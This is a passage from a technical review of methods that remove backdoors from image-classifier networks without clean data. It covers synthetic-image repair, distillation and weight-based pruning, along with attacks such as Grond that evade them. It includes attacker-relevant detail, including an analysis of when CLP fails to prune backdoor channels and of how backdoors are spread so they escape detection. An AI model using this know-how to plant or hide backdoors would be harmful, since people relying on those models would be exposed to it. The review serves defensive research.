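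They traced the problem to two kinds of instability. First, the synthetic images were easier to push into another class. The input change that I-BAU found had a norm of 41.4 with clean images but only 32.2 with GMI's images, so I-BAU could train the network to resist these smaller changes without teaching it to resist the real trigger. The second kind of instability reduces accuracy. Fine-tuning on images that the network already fits well barely changes its weights, but the loss was still steep on many synthetic images, so fine-tuning on them disrupted what the network had learned.

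Chen and colleagues' method, FRED, adds a penalty for each problem:

- L_mp = ‖∇_θ L(f(G(z)), y)‖₁, which is small when the image would hardly change the weights θ
- L_dp = −cos(f(G(z)), f(G(z) + δ)), which is low when adding δ hardly changes the direction of the outputs

FRED alternates between adjusting a batch of 40 images and adjusting a single perturbation, δ, to disturb them as much as possible. Against a square trigger on traffic signs, I-BAU reached 86.5% accuracy and a 10.1% attack success rate with GMI's images. With images made using both penalties, accuracy rose to 94.5% and the attack success rate fell to 5.9%.

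The right weight for L_mp depends on the task. Chen and colleagues chose the value that gave the lowest total loss. A defender can do the same, since this requires no triggered images.

### What FRED still takes from outside

FRED needs no in-distribution data, but its GAN needs a large public dataset of the same general kind. Chen and colleagues used celebrity photographs for a face-recognition model (PubFig), Chinese traffic signs for German ones, and STL-10 for CIFAR-10. The public images don't have to cover the same classes, although STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

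Chen and colleagues also tried training the GAN on different public datasets to repair a CIFAR-10 network with an input-aware backdoor. With Tiny ImageNet, the repaired network had 89% ACC and 2% ASR, about as good as with CIFAR-10 itself (87% and 1%). Caltech-256 gave the worst result, 80% ACC and 24% ASR. It was the smallest of the four datasets, with about 30,000 images, and they suspect that the GAN trained poorly on it. For a hospital's scanner model, there might be no public dataset even that large.

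The table gives averages for I-BAU with different sets of images. The clean and synthetic sets had 20 images per class on GTSRB and PubFig and 40 on CIFAR-10. The last row uses the whole public dataset, which the suspect model labelled.

| Images given to I-BAU | GTSRB, 8 attacks: ACC / ASR (%) | CIFAR-10, 9 attacks | PubFig, 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 97.1 / 99.8 | 91.8 / 97.3 | 91.7 / 100.0 |
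| Clean | 96.6 / 4.5 | 85.0 / 7.1 | 86.0 / 17.0 |
| FRED | 93.0 / 7.1 | 81.0 / 6.1 | 81.7 / 20.3 |
| GMI | 88.1 / 21.9 | 79.1 / 10.4 | 80.0 / 32.7 |
| Plain inversion | 62.8 / 25.9 | 45.6 / 25.4 | 14.3 / 34.0 |
| Public images | 63.2 / 32.0 | 48.0 / 15.8 | 4.7 / 3.4 |

Repair with FRED's images left accuracy about four points lower than repair with clean images and removed the backdoors nearly as well. Chen and colleagues describe the results as on par with clean data or better, which slightly overstates them. The clean images in this comparison came from the network's own training set, and Wei and colleagues found that such images remove backdoors less reliably than images the network has not seen.

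The CIFAR-10 averages also understate the loss of accuracy, because one network's ACC rose from 76% to 89% during the repair. Without that network, I-BAU loses nearly 14 points with FRED's images and about nine with clean images. The Blended backdoor on PubFig still worked 52% of the time after repair with FRED's images, but it also worked 44% of the time after repair with clean images.

FRED's images also worked with other defences. Across six CIFAR-10 backdoors, the average ASR after Neural Cleanse was 15% with FRED's images, 16% with clean images and 74% with images from plain inversion.

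### Adding one real image per class

A defender who has a few real images can use them to guide the inversion. FRED then adds a third penalty, the distance between the network's features for a synthetic image and its features for real images of the same class. Chen and colleagues tested this with one real image per class and 20 synthetic ones, on one attack per dataset. The Smooth attack uses a faint, smooth pattern as its trigger.

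| Dataset and attack | 1 real: ACC / ASR (%) | 1 real + 20 synthetic | 20 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, Smooth | 93 / 100 | 98 / 0 | 98 / 1 |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 52 / 18 | 85 / 1 | 82 / 3 |
| PubFig, watermark | 44 / 35 | 86 / 0 | 86 / 3 |

The combination slightly beats 20 real images in all three cases, but most of its improvement over a single real image comes from the synthetic images. With no real images, FRED reached 97 / 2, 85 / 5 and 83 / 3 on the same attacks.

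### Distillation that copies the backdoor

Data-free distillation doesn't need a public dataset. It trains a generator G and a student S against the suspect model T, the teacher:

max over G, min over S of E_z [ d(T(G(z)), S(G(z))) ]

Here d measures how far apart the two networks' outputs are. The generator is trained to produce images on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ, and the student is trained to match the teacher on those images. As the student improves, the generator has to produce new kinds of images, so the student should eventually copy the teacher's behaviour on all inputs.

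Data-free distillation can pass the teacher's backdoor to the student. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, distilled CIFAR-10 teachers with ten different backdoors into small new students. None of the backdoors transferred when they used 10,000 clean images, but when they used three data-free methods, between three and eight of the ten transferred with an ASR above 90%, depending on the method.

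Researchers have identified two ways a backdoor can pass from the teacher to the student, one of which is through the synthetic images. The generator is rewarded for producing images on which the two models' outputs differ. A new student has no backdoor, so its outputs differ from the teacher's on triggered images, and the generator may move towards producing the trigger.

The other route is through the teacher's outputs. One of the three methods uses patches cut from a single large photograph instead of generated images. The teacher had no part in making these patches, but its outputs on them still passed on a watermark backdoor with an ASR of 100%. To find out why, Hong and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the outputs that a teacher gives for triggered images. It flagged three to four times as many patches for the watermark backdoor as for one that failed to transfer. Some ordinary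 patches evidently resemble the trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor slightly, as Pang and colleagues suspected of the web images in their distillation tests. The same experiment on generated images was inconclusive, so the evidence for the first route is weaker.

The CMI method produced much more realistic images than the basic generator, but this didn't help remove the backdoor. On the watermark backdoor, CMI's student had an accuracy (ACC) of 89.1%, compared with 82.7% for the basic generator's student, but its attack success rate (ASR) was 99.0%.

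Backdoors also transfer to the student on datasets other than CIFAR-10. Every backdoor that Hong and colleagues tried on traffic signs transferred, which they attributed to the low variety of images within each class. On PubFig, the watermark backdoor reached an ASR of 88.6% in the student.

### A filter for images and a check on the student

Hong and colleagues' countermeasure, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD (ABD), addresses each route separately.

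To screen the images, ABD makes copies of the teacher and randomly shuffles the channels in their last few layers. This ruins the predictions for ordinary images because those predictions depend on many channels, but a triggered image often keeps its prediction because the trigger relies on only a few. ABD penalises the generator for making images whose predicted class survives the shuffling. If there is no generator, it gives such images less weight in the distillation.

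To counter backdoor behavior that the student may learn from the teacher's outputs, the method runs adversarial unlearning on the student near the end of training. This needs no labels because the perturbation δ only has to change the student's own outputs.

The table averages the ten attacks for distillation with the basic generator.

| Network | ACC (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 92.8 | 98.7 |
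| Student, data-free | 78.3 | 48.3 |
| Student, data-free with ABD | 72.3 | 10.3 |
| Student, 10,000 clean images | 75.5 | 5.5 |

ABD removed most of the backdoors, but one square trigger still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 33%. Neither filtering nor unlearning was enough alone to remove the watermark backdoor. In a test without ABD's usual selection of shuffled copies, the watermark's ASR was 57% after filtering, 44% after unlearning, and 22.5% after both.

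The student is 20 points less accurate than the teacher, mostly because distillation trains a smaller network from scratch. ABD is therefore useful to someone who wanted a smaller model anyway, but using it to repair an existing model loses a lot of accuracy.

### DHBE and its restriction on the student

Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, build the defence into the distillation from the start. Their student begins as a copy of the suspect model, and a second generator, P, makes small patches that stand in for triggers. The three networks play one adversarial game:

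max over G and P, min over S of E [ ‖T(x) − S(x)‖₁ + λ ‖S(x) − S(x + p)‖₁ ], with x = G(z) and p = P(z′)

The first term makes the student copy the teacher. The second term is the restriction that the student's output must stay the same when a patch appears anywhere on the image. P repeatedly searches for the patch that changes the student's output most, so the student must next unlearn any backdoor it copies from the teacher.

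The restriction has to cover the trigger without making the student ignore real differences between classes. Yan and colleagues use patches of 5 × 5 pixels in three colours, so with pixel values between 0 and 1, a patch can change an image by at most 75 in total. They estimate that turning cats into dogs, the two closest classes in CIFAR-10, takes a total change of about 283. The restriction can therefore cover a small patch and still stay well below the difference between classes.

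A trigger that covers the whole image can change it by more than the distance from the cat class to the dog class. For example, blending a pattern into a CIFAR-10 image at 10% opacity can change it by up to 307. Yan and colleagues tested DHBE only on square patches, so their results don't show whether it removes Blended, SIG or WaNet backdoors.

Within that limit, DHBE works very well. Across nine CIFAR-10 backdoors, it reduced average accuracy from 94.95% to 94.27% and ASR from 87.3% to 1.6%. Fine-tuning with 2,000 clean images left accuracy at 90.6% and ASR at 14.3%. A method that models the whole range of possible triggers did about as well as DHBE (94.2% accuracy and 0.3% ASR), but it used 1,000 clean images, and Yan and colleagues supplied the target class.

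Distillation without the restriction left an average ASR of 50%, close to the 48% in Hong and colleagues' tests. With the restriction, values of λ from 0.01 to 0.2 all worked, which helps a defender who can't measure the ASR.

DHBE also did well in a harsher test, in which the attacker stamped the same trigger on each image nine times. With nine copies instead of one, the average ASR rose from 2% to 61% for networks repaired by fine-tuning and from 4% to 62% for those repaired by neural attention distillation, but only from 0.05% to 1.2% for those repaired by DHBE. The networks repaired by the first two methods had passed the ordinary test but still responded weakly to the trigger.

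The main practical cost is time. DHBE took about six hours on one graphics card, compared with a few minutes for ANP.

### Why FRED's images appear free of triggers

FRED's images work almost as well as clean ones, even though distillation readily copies backdoors. Chen and colleagues checked the images for triggers. They generated 100 images per traffic-sign class from networks with several kinds of backdoor and ran a detector that had found every trigger in a held-out test. The detector flagged none of the images, even after the researchers tried to push them towards triggered versions of themselves.

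The likely reason is that FRED's generator was trained on public images and then frozen. The suspect model can affect which of the generator's possible images are produced, but it can't change the generator so that it produces a trigger. Data-free distillation, by contrast, trains the generator using the suspect model.

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that a well-trained GAN can't produce triggered images. It shows that a generator able to do so can't be within ε of equilibrium with its discriminator, where in the most favourable case

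ε < ½ · (1/(L√2))^p · exp(−B²/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1)

Here p is the number of entries in z, L bounds how fast the image changes with z, and B is the norm of z beyond which the images stop making sense. With p = 100 and L = 1, this limit is below 10⁻⁷⁹. No real training run gets that close to equilibrium, so the proof offers no practical assurance, and the evidence has to come from the detector tests.

Those tests check for a visible trigger, but Hong and colleagues' patches showed that an image can activate a backdoor without one. FRED is partly protected because it labels each image with the class it was made for instead of copying the teacher's full outputs. It is still vulnerable in the target class, because an image made for that class that partly activates the backdoor would get the attacker's label.

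FRED's L_dp favours robust images, meaning those that are hard to push into another class, and this could become a problem with a different generator. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied teachers trained to behave differently on a hidden kind of input, including triggered images. Many generators try to match statistics stored in the teacher's normalisation layers. These statistics partly reflect the hidden inputs, so the synthetic images drift towards them. The hidden inputs were also unusually robust, so the paper's filter distils only from the fragile images and trains the student to disagree with the teacher on the robust ones. L_dp seems harmless when the generator can't produce triggers, but adding it to a generator trained against the suspect model might select the triggered images.

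The public images need checking too. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, 2025) showed that poisoned images can give a student a backdoor even when its teacher has none. Chen and colleagues' GAN was fairly resistant to such poisoning. When they put one kind of trigger on half of the GAN's training images, the detector found that trigger in only 2% of the GAN's output.

### Larger images and more classes

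The suspect model constrains a synthetic image only through its outputs and internal features. In a larger image, a greater number of meaningless patterns can satisfy the same constraints, because the number of pixel values grows with the square of the image's width. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, a 64 × 64 image has 12,288 and a standard 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 150,528. More classes also mean more images to make and finer differences between classes. At FRED's rate of 20 images per class, ImageNet-1K would need 20,000 synthetic images.

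DHBE's results follow the expected trend, with one exception. For each dataset, the table averages results over two BadNets backdoors, one with a 3 × 3 pixel trigger and one with a 5 × 5 pixel trigger.

| Dataset | Image width | Classes | ACC before / after (%) | Points lost | Higher ASR of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 10 | 95.1 / 94.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 100 | 77.3 / 75.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
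| Mini-ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 68.6 / 65.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| VGGFace2 | 64 | 100 | 96.8 / 96.1 | 0.7 | 6.5 |

Accuracy fell less than a quarter as much on VGGFace2, a set of face photographs, as on Mini-ImageNet, which has the same image size and number of classes. Aligned faces vary much less than photographs of a hundred kinds of object, so a generator has less variation to reproduce. Variety within the data probably matters as much as size, which would also explain why separately generated images worked so much better on traffic signs than on Tiny ImageNet in Wei and colleagues' tests.

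The limit on patch size also has to grow with the image. A 5 × 5 patch on a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image covers the same share as a 35 × 35 patch on a 224 × 224 photograph. DHBE would have to search far more possible patches at that size, and Yan and colleagues tested no images wider than 64 pixels.

In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) distilled ImageNet classifiers using images rendered with graphics software. The students had an ACC of only about 15%, compared with 59% to 70% when they learned from real ImageNet photographs. This gives some idea of how difficult distillation with synthetic images is at full scale, but it isn't a test of FRED or DHBE because the rendered images weren't made from the suspect model.

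The backdoor, which Lee and colleagues had designed to survive distillation, kept an ASR of at least 94.8% in those students. Their attack finds a pattern that many ordinary photographs already contain, such as a common texture in the bottom right corner, and relabels those photographs as the target class. Distillation with clean ImageNet photographs cut the ASR of a BadNets backdoor from 99% to 0.1%, but left this one at about 95% or more because the clean photographs contained the trigger. *BackWeak* (2025) describes a related attack that hides the backdoor in slight shifts of the teacher's outputs on ordinary images. A generator that reproduced the training data perfectly would therefore also reproduce the images that transfer these backdoors to the student.

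## Repair from the weights alone

A defender can also repair a network without images, using only its weights. The first method of this kind, Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor. In the original experiments, it cut the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99% to 3% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Two later methods look for other traces of the backdoor in the weights and try to restore the accuracy lost in the repair. All three work best when the backdoor occupies a small, conspicuous part of the network, which an attacker who controls training can avoid.

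### How CLP scores a channel

A trigger changes an image slightly and the prediction completely, so some part of the network must magnify it. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, look for that part with the Lipschitz constant, which measures how much a function can magnify a change in its input. For a function g, it is the smallest L for which

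‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′

For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm σ(W), the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. ReLU, a non-linear function that sets negative values to zero, never increases the distance between two inputs, so its constant is 1. The constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants.

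The channel Lipschitz constant applies this idea to the path from the input image to a single channel. For channel k of layer l, it satisfies

Lip(channel k) ≤ ‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_{l−1})

where w_k is the part of layer l's weights that belongs to channel k. The right-hand side requires only the weights.

CLP compares channels only within a layer. These channels share the same earlier layers, so the product of those layers' spectral norms is the same for each and doesn't affect the comparison. CLP is therefore an outlier test on the norm of each channel's own weights. It can miss a channel whose weights have an ordinary norm but align with the directions that the earlier layers magnify most.

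Batch normalisation needs an adjustment. After training, it divides each channel's output by a recorded standard deviation and multiplies it by a trained scale, both of which are fixed numbers. CLP merges this step into the preceding convolution. For a channel with scale γ and recorded variance v, the merged weights are

w′ = γ w / √(v + ε)

with a tiny ε that prevents division by zero. The variance comes from the training data, but the model file contains it. A channel that was quiet for most of training has a small v, which enlarges its merged weights. This might help backdoor channels stand out, since they respond to only a small share of the training images.

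For a convolutional channel that reads 64 input channels of 32 × 32 values, the full matrix has 1,024 rows and 65,536 columns. Zheng and colleagues instead approximate its spectral norm by reshaping the channel's kernel into a small matrix, with a row for each input channel and a column for each kernel position (64 × 9 for a 3 × 3 kernel), and taking the spectral norm of that. They found the results acceptable, but the approximation is no longer an upper bound. For a 3 × 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, the true norm can be up to three times as large. CLP can misrank two channels if this factor differs between them.

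### When outliers hide each other

For each layer, CLP calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation s of the channel norms and prunes every channel whose norm is above

μ + u·s

The only setting is u, which Zheng and colleagues set to 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet.

Outliers raise the mean and the standard deviation, and so they raise the threshold that is supposed to catch them. Take an invented layer of 64 channels in which a few have a norm of 2 and all others a norm of 1, with u = 3. (The example and its arithmetic do not come from Zheng and colleagues.)

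| Channels with norm 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.12 | 1.39 | CLP prunes it |
| 6 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 1.97 | CLP prunes all six |
| 7 | 1.11 | 0.31 | 2.05 | All seven escape |
| 8 | 1.13 | 0.33 | 2.12 | All eight escape |

More generally, suppose that a share p of the channels has a norm that exceeds the norm of the rest by d. The mean is then pd above the lower norm, and the standard deviation is d√(p(1 − p)). CLP prunes the outliers if

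d > pd + u·d·√(p(1 − p)), which simplifies to p < 1/(1 + u²)

The gap d cancels, so eight channels with a norm of 100 would also go unpruned. The limit on such channels is 10% of the layer for u = 3 and under 4% for u = 5. By the same formula, CLP with u = 3 can never prune anything in a layer of ten or fewer channels.

The cut-off is less sharp in a real layer, where norms vary. Still, a backdoor could conceivably occupy 10% of a layer. ANP removed about 5% of a network's neurons to eliminate a Blended backdoor, though some of them may have been unrelated to the trigger. Lowering u to 2 would raise the limit to 20%, but CLP would then prune more healthy channels.

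### Results with CLP

Zheng and colleagues tested whether channels with large norms respond more to the trigger. They measured each channel's trigger-activated change, which is the average distance between its outputs for the same image with and without the trigger. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, a few channels in some layers reacted far more strongly than the others, and most of these channels had an abnormally high Lipschitz bound. Zheng and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient, and their plot covers only this attack.

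The pruning results cover more attacks. The Trojan attack in the table optimises its trigger to activate chosen neurons. Each cell gives ACC / ASR in per cent for ResNet-18 at a 10% poisoning rate.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after CLP | Tiny ImageNet, before | Tiny ImageNet, after CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 93.9 / 100.0 | 93.5 / 1.4 | 63.0 / 99.9 | 62.9 / 0.6 |
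| BadNets, a target for each class | 94.6 / 93.9 | 93.7 / 1.1 | – | – |
| Trojan | 94.1 / 100.0 | 93.5 / 2.1 | 64.1 / 100.0 | 63.9 / 0.8 |
| Clean-label | 93.1 / 100.0 | 91.9 / 2.8 | 64.9 / 84.7 | 64.7 / 0.4 |
| Blended | 94.2 / 99.6 | 94.1 / 1.9 | 63.3 / 99.7 | 63.1 / 0.7 |
| Input-aware | 93.9 / 97.9 | 92.8 / 9.9 | 61.4 / 98.3 | 59.1 / 8.7 |
| WaNet | 94.5 / 99.7 | 94.1 / 0.6 | 60.8 / 99.9 | 59.5 / 1.6 |
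| SSBA | – | – | 66.5 / 99.8 | 63.5 / 0.4 |

CLP reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Tiny ImageNet. It took 2.9 seconds on a 2014 CPU, while ANP took 22 seconds on a GPU.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that CLP beats four methods that were given 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. That comparison is doubtful because their figures for ANP and neural attention distillation are identical to two decimals in three of the seven CIFAR-10 rows, a match that separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce.

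They varied the poisoning rate as well. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the clean-label backdoor kept an ASR of about 10%, and CLP reduced the other four they tried to below 4%. (The published table seems to have its 1% and 10% labels swapped, since the row marked 1% mostly repeats the main results.)

The method's only setting, u, is hard to choose. As u falls, the attack success rate drops first and accuracy later, and any value between the two drops works. For Blended, that range is about 3 to 5. It is narrowest for the clean-label attack, whose channels stand out less. The best value for a VGG-16 network was about 9, which would not have worked on the other architectures. Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 to 4 but used 5 for Tiny ImageNet. A defender without data can't measure accuracy, so can't tell when u is badly chosen.

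### Finding backdoor neurons with noise

Lin, Liu and colleagues' *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (2024) introduces Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing (OTBR), which looks at how a neuron's weights change when the network is trained to perform badly. Min and colleagues' ULRL and Li and colleagues' magnitude-based pruning both did something similar with clean images. OTBR instead uses noise images, in which every pixel value is a random number between 0 and 1, and gives each image a random label. The defender only has to know the number of classes, which can be read from the network's final layer.

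This random unlearning raises the network's loss on the noise for 20 steps, with 256 new images at each step. OTBR then scores each neuron by its weight change,

NWC_j = ‖θ_j(after) − θ_j(before)‖₁

which adds up the absolute changes of all its weights. It goes back to the original network and prunes the 5% of neurons with the highest scores.

Lin and colleagues found that the weight changes from unlearning noise correlated positively with those from unlearning triggered images, in the last convolutional layer of a BadNets and a Blended network. In the first few steps, unlearning noise lowered both ACC and ASR. After more steps, the network reached a low ACC and a high ASR, as it did when unlearning clean images. This agrees with Min and colleagues' view that a backdoor makes it easy for a network to misclassify images, whatever images it trains on.

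### Refilling the pruned neurons

Pruning 5% of the neurons removes the backdoor but can severely reduce the network's accuracy, which fell to 41% on the SSBA model. A defender with clean images would then fine-tune the pruned network. OTBR instead restores what the pruned network lost by using the original network, which is still accurate but contains the backdoor.

For this it uses optimal transport, a method for moving mass from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. In each layer, the n neurons of the pruned network hold equal amounts of mass. The neuron positions of the original network receive it, and position j has to receive a share β_j in proportion to its weight change. OTBR finds the plan T that solves

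min over T ≥ 0 of Σ T_ij C_ij, subject to Σ_j T_ij = 1/n and Σ_i T_ij = β_j

where C_ij is the squared distance between the weights of neuron i in the pruned network and neuron j in the original. The new weights at position j are the average of the pruned network's neurons, weighted by how much mass each one sent there. OTBR adjusts the next layer's incoming connections to match and moves on.

The suspicious positions have the largest shares to fill, so they draw on many neurons and end up with blends of the healthy ones whose weights are most similar. In the final step, OTBR averages this transported network θ̃ with the original:

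θ* = λ θ̃ + (1 − λ) θ_original

with λ = 0.5. The table shows what each step contributes on four CIFAR-10 backdoors, as ACC / ASR in per cent.

| Attack | Pruning only | Pruned and original networks averaged directly | Averaged after transport (OTBR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.0 / 1.6 | 91.3 / 81.1 | 90.1 / 1.1 |
| Blended | 69.1 / 4.7 | 92.1 / 16.8 | 92.0 / 1.6 |
| LF | 54.2 / 0.8 | 91.0 / 60.4 | 87.7 / 9.7 |
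| SSBA | 40.6 / 0.0 | 89.8 / 40.6 | 85.3 / 9.5 |

Lin and colleagues explain the result as dilution, in which the averaging weakens the backdoor more than the normal behaviour. Dilution can't fully explain it, because direct averaging also halves the weights of every pruned neuron, by averaging them with zero, yet it left an average attack success rate of 50%. Much of the repair must therefore come from the healthy weights that transport puts in the pruned positions. The choice of positions also matters, because the repair no longer worked consistently when Lin and colleagues gave every position the same share of mass, or a random share.

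They tested the full method on PreAct-ResNet18 at a poisoning rate of 10%.

| Dataset | Attacks | Before: ACC / ASR (%) | After OTBR | Largest loss of ACC (points) | Highest remaining ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 92.3 / 97.2 | 88.6 / 5.8 | 7.6 (SSBA) | 10.9 (WaNet) |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 66.4 / 95.3 | 64.1 / 3.4 | 5.6 (input-aware) | 8.2 (WaNet) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5 | 56.3 / 99.2 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 6.1 (input-aware) | 3.9 (SSBA) |

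Lin and colleagues use a fairly lenient standard, counting a repair as successful if it lowers accuracy by less than ten points and leaves an ASR below 20%. OTBR succeeded in all 16 cases. ANP, the best of the five methods with access to clean data, succeeded in ten using 5% of the training set, and CLP succeeded in only two. None of the seven attacks was clean-label, though, and that was the type for which CLP's setting had to be chosen most carefully.

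OTBR lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.7 points on average, several times the loss Zheng and colleagues reported for CLP. It also lowers the accuracy of networks that need no repair. When only 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images carried the BadNets trigger, the backdoor did not take hold and the ASR was 1.2% before repair, but OTBR lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. A BadNets model trained on Tiny ImageNet with 1% poisoned images lost nearly nine points, close to the largest loss that still counts as a success.

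OTBR seems to work across a range of settings, which matters to a defender who can't tune them. On a BadNets model, pruning anywhere from 5% to 25% of the neurons worked, as did values of λ from 0.4 to 0.8. OTBR was less effective on other architectures. For example, an LF backdoor in a VGG-19 network still had an attack success rate of 18.4% after repair.

### Repair by compression

Compression makes a network smaller by removing what contributes least to its predictions. Phan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Clean and Compact*, combine it with backdoor removal. Their method starts by splitting each layer's weights into rank components. For a matrix,

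W = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each component of the singular value decomposition links an input direction v_i to an output direction u_i, with strength given by the singular value σ_i. The largest singular value is the spectral norm. CLP looks for channels with large weights, while Clean and Compact looks for strong directions, which can involve all of a layer's channels. For convolutions, Phan and colleagues use a related decomposition that treats input and output channels separately.

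The method then changes both ends of the range of singular values:

1. It converts the singular values of each layer to standard deviations from their mean and scales down the components that lie above a threshold, set to 4.
2. It ranks the remaining components of all layers together and drops the weakest until the network has the desired size.

Phan and colleagues tested the idea behind the first step using a network with a WaNet backdoor. As they lowered the threshold, the last convolutional layer responded less and less to triggered images, while its response to clean images hardly changed.

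The full method uses more than the weights, since it ends with fine-tuning on 5,120 synthetic images. Phan and colleagues generate these images from the cleaned and compressed network by matching the statistics in its normalisation layers. The original backdoored network is the teacher, and fine-tuning updates only the student's normalisation layers. To keep the backdoor from returning, the student is also trained to give different outputs from the teacher on adversarial examples, which stand in for triggered images as they do in Progressive Backdoor Erasing.

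An ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the steps, again as ACC / ASR in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Scaling only | Fine-tuning only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.1 / 98.0 | 92.0 / 14.3 | 93.9 / 96.7 | 92.3 / 4.5 |
| Blended | 93.5 / 99.7 | 88.6 / 10.8 | 93.4 / 85.0 | 90.6 / 2.6 |
| Input-aware | 94.3 / 99.6 | 92.4 / 1.5 | 93.7 / 99.9 | 93.1 / 0.9 |
| WaNet | 93.7 / 99.3 | 88.1 / 3.0 | 94.0 / 78.9 | 91.5 / 1.8 |

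Scaling accounts for most of the backdoor removal and needs no images, but it lowers accuracy by about five points on Blended and WaNet. The synthetic images recover less than half of that loss on Blended and more than half on WaNet.

The method can compress a network with little loss of accuracy. Averaged over eight backdoors, a network of half the original size had 92.3% ACC and 2.8% ASR, and one of a quarter the size had 91.2% and 2.1%. The smaller network ran 1.8 times as fast. When Phan and colleagues made ANP and CLP prune half the network, accuracy mostly fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. This is weak evidence about their value as repairs, since both normally remove only a few neurons. The compression method lost more accuracy on a task with more classes. Over four backdoors on CIFAR-100, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 67.1%, with an ASR of 3.6%.

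### Backdoors without outlying channels

An attacker who trains the network can ensure that no small group of channels carries the backdoor. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tested 12 existing attacks, many of which hide the trigger from human inspectors or make triggered images produce ordinary activations in the network's later layers. On CIFAR-10, each of the 12 failed against at least one pruning or fine-tuning defence.

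These attacks could be detected from the weights. For ten of them, Xu and colleagues pruned the channels with the highest trigger-activated change, measured with the real trigger. For each attack, some cut-off removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high, so the backdoor channels were separate from the ones that normal predictions need.

The Grond attack removes this separation by spreading the backdoor over many channels during training. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. Reconstructive neuron pruning makes the network unlearn clean images and then recover, which exposes neurons that the normal task doesn't need.

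| Repair of Grond | Clean data | ACC / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.4 / 98.0 |
| CLP | None | 93.3 / 87.9 |
| ANP | 1% | 91.4 / 94.0 |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 1% | 91.8 / 85.2 |
| I-BAU | 1% | 90.4 / 93.9 |
| FT-SAM | 1% | 92.0 / 80.1 |

CLP did not remove the backdoor and left accuracy almost unchanged, probably because it found little to prune. FT-SAM, which uses 500 clean images, had cut the success rate of most older backdoors to a few per cent, but this one still worked four times out of five.

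On German traffic signs and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Grond kept an ASR of 93% to 94% after CLP. The ImageNet figure is weaker evidence that hiding the backdoor in the weights defeats CLP, because it comes from InceptionNeXt, a newer architecture. In a separate CIFAR-10 test on that architecture, Xu and colleagues left out the part of the attack that does the hiding, and the ASR after CLP was still 96.6%. That part did matter against FT-SAM, where the ASR was 2.4% without it and 92.0% with it.

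An attack may not need to be designed to hide in the weights to escape CLP. In the same tests, two older attacks without such a design kept an ASR of 98% or more after CLP. One of them, Narcissus, uses a trigger that exploits genuine features of the target class, so its backdoor may share channels with normal predictions.

Xu and colleagues tried two defences designed for Grond, and both failed. They first pruned channels by trigger-activated change, with full knowledge of the trigger. This weakened the backdoor but also reduced accuracy. If knowing the trigger isn't enough to separate the backdoor channels from the useful ones, a score computed from the weights alone is unlikely to be. They then added random noise to the normalisation layers. At the strongest setting, accuracy dropped to 84%, while the ASR was still 99.7%.

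They did not test OTBR or Clean and Compact. OTBR doesn't depend on unusually large weights, but it replaces only 5% of the neurons, and the failure of reconstructive neuron pruning suggests that unlearning would not pick the right ones. In their own test of Clean and Compact, Phan and colleagues used an attacker who knows the method and applies its scaling step throughout training. The ASR after repair stayed below 4% for all four backdoors. But those were older attacks with conventional triggers, and the repair included fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to an attack like Grond.

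Hiding a backdoor in the weights may also make it less effective. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) retrained Grond alongside nine other attacks. Two of the researchers had worked on the original attack. On CIFAR-10, the ASR before repair was 92.9% with 5% of the images poisoned and 76.6% with 0.3%, compared with 98.0% and 90.1% in the original study. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was only about 60%, even at the higher of the two poisoning rates they tried. Part of this weakness may come from leaving the labels unchanged, because Narcissus does the same and also did worse on those datasets.

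Tajalli and colleagues measured how conspicuous each attack is in the image, in the network's features and in the weights. No type of attack was inconspicuous in all three. Grond was among the least conspicuous in the weights, but it belongs to a group whose triggers changed the image more than most. A defender can't use this difference directly, because measuring it requires both the original image and its triggered version. Xu and colleagues also report that Grond evaded two detectors that screen incoming images for triggers.

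Scoring by channel norms was not possible for the vision transformer in the same study, because the measure is defined for convolutional channels. CLP as published therefore cannot prune a transformer's attention layers.

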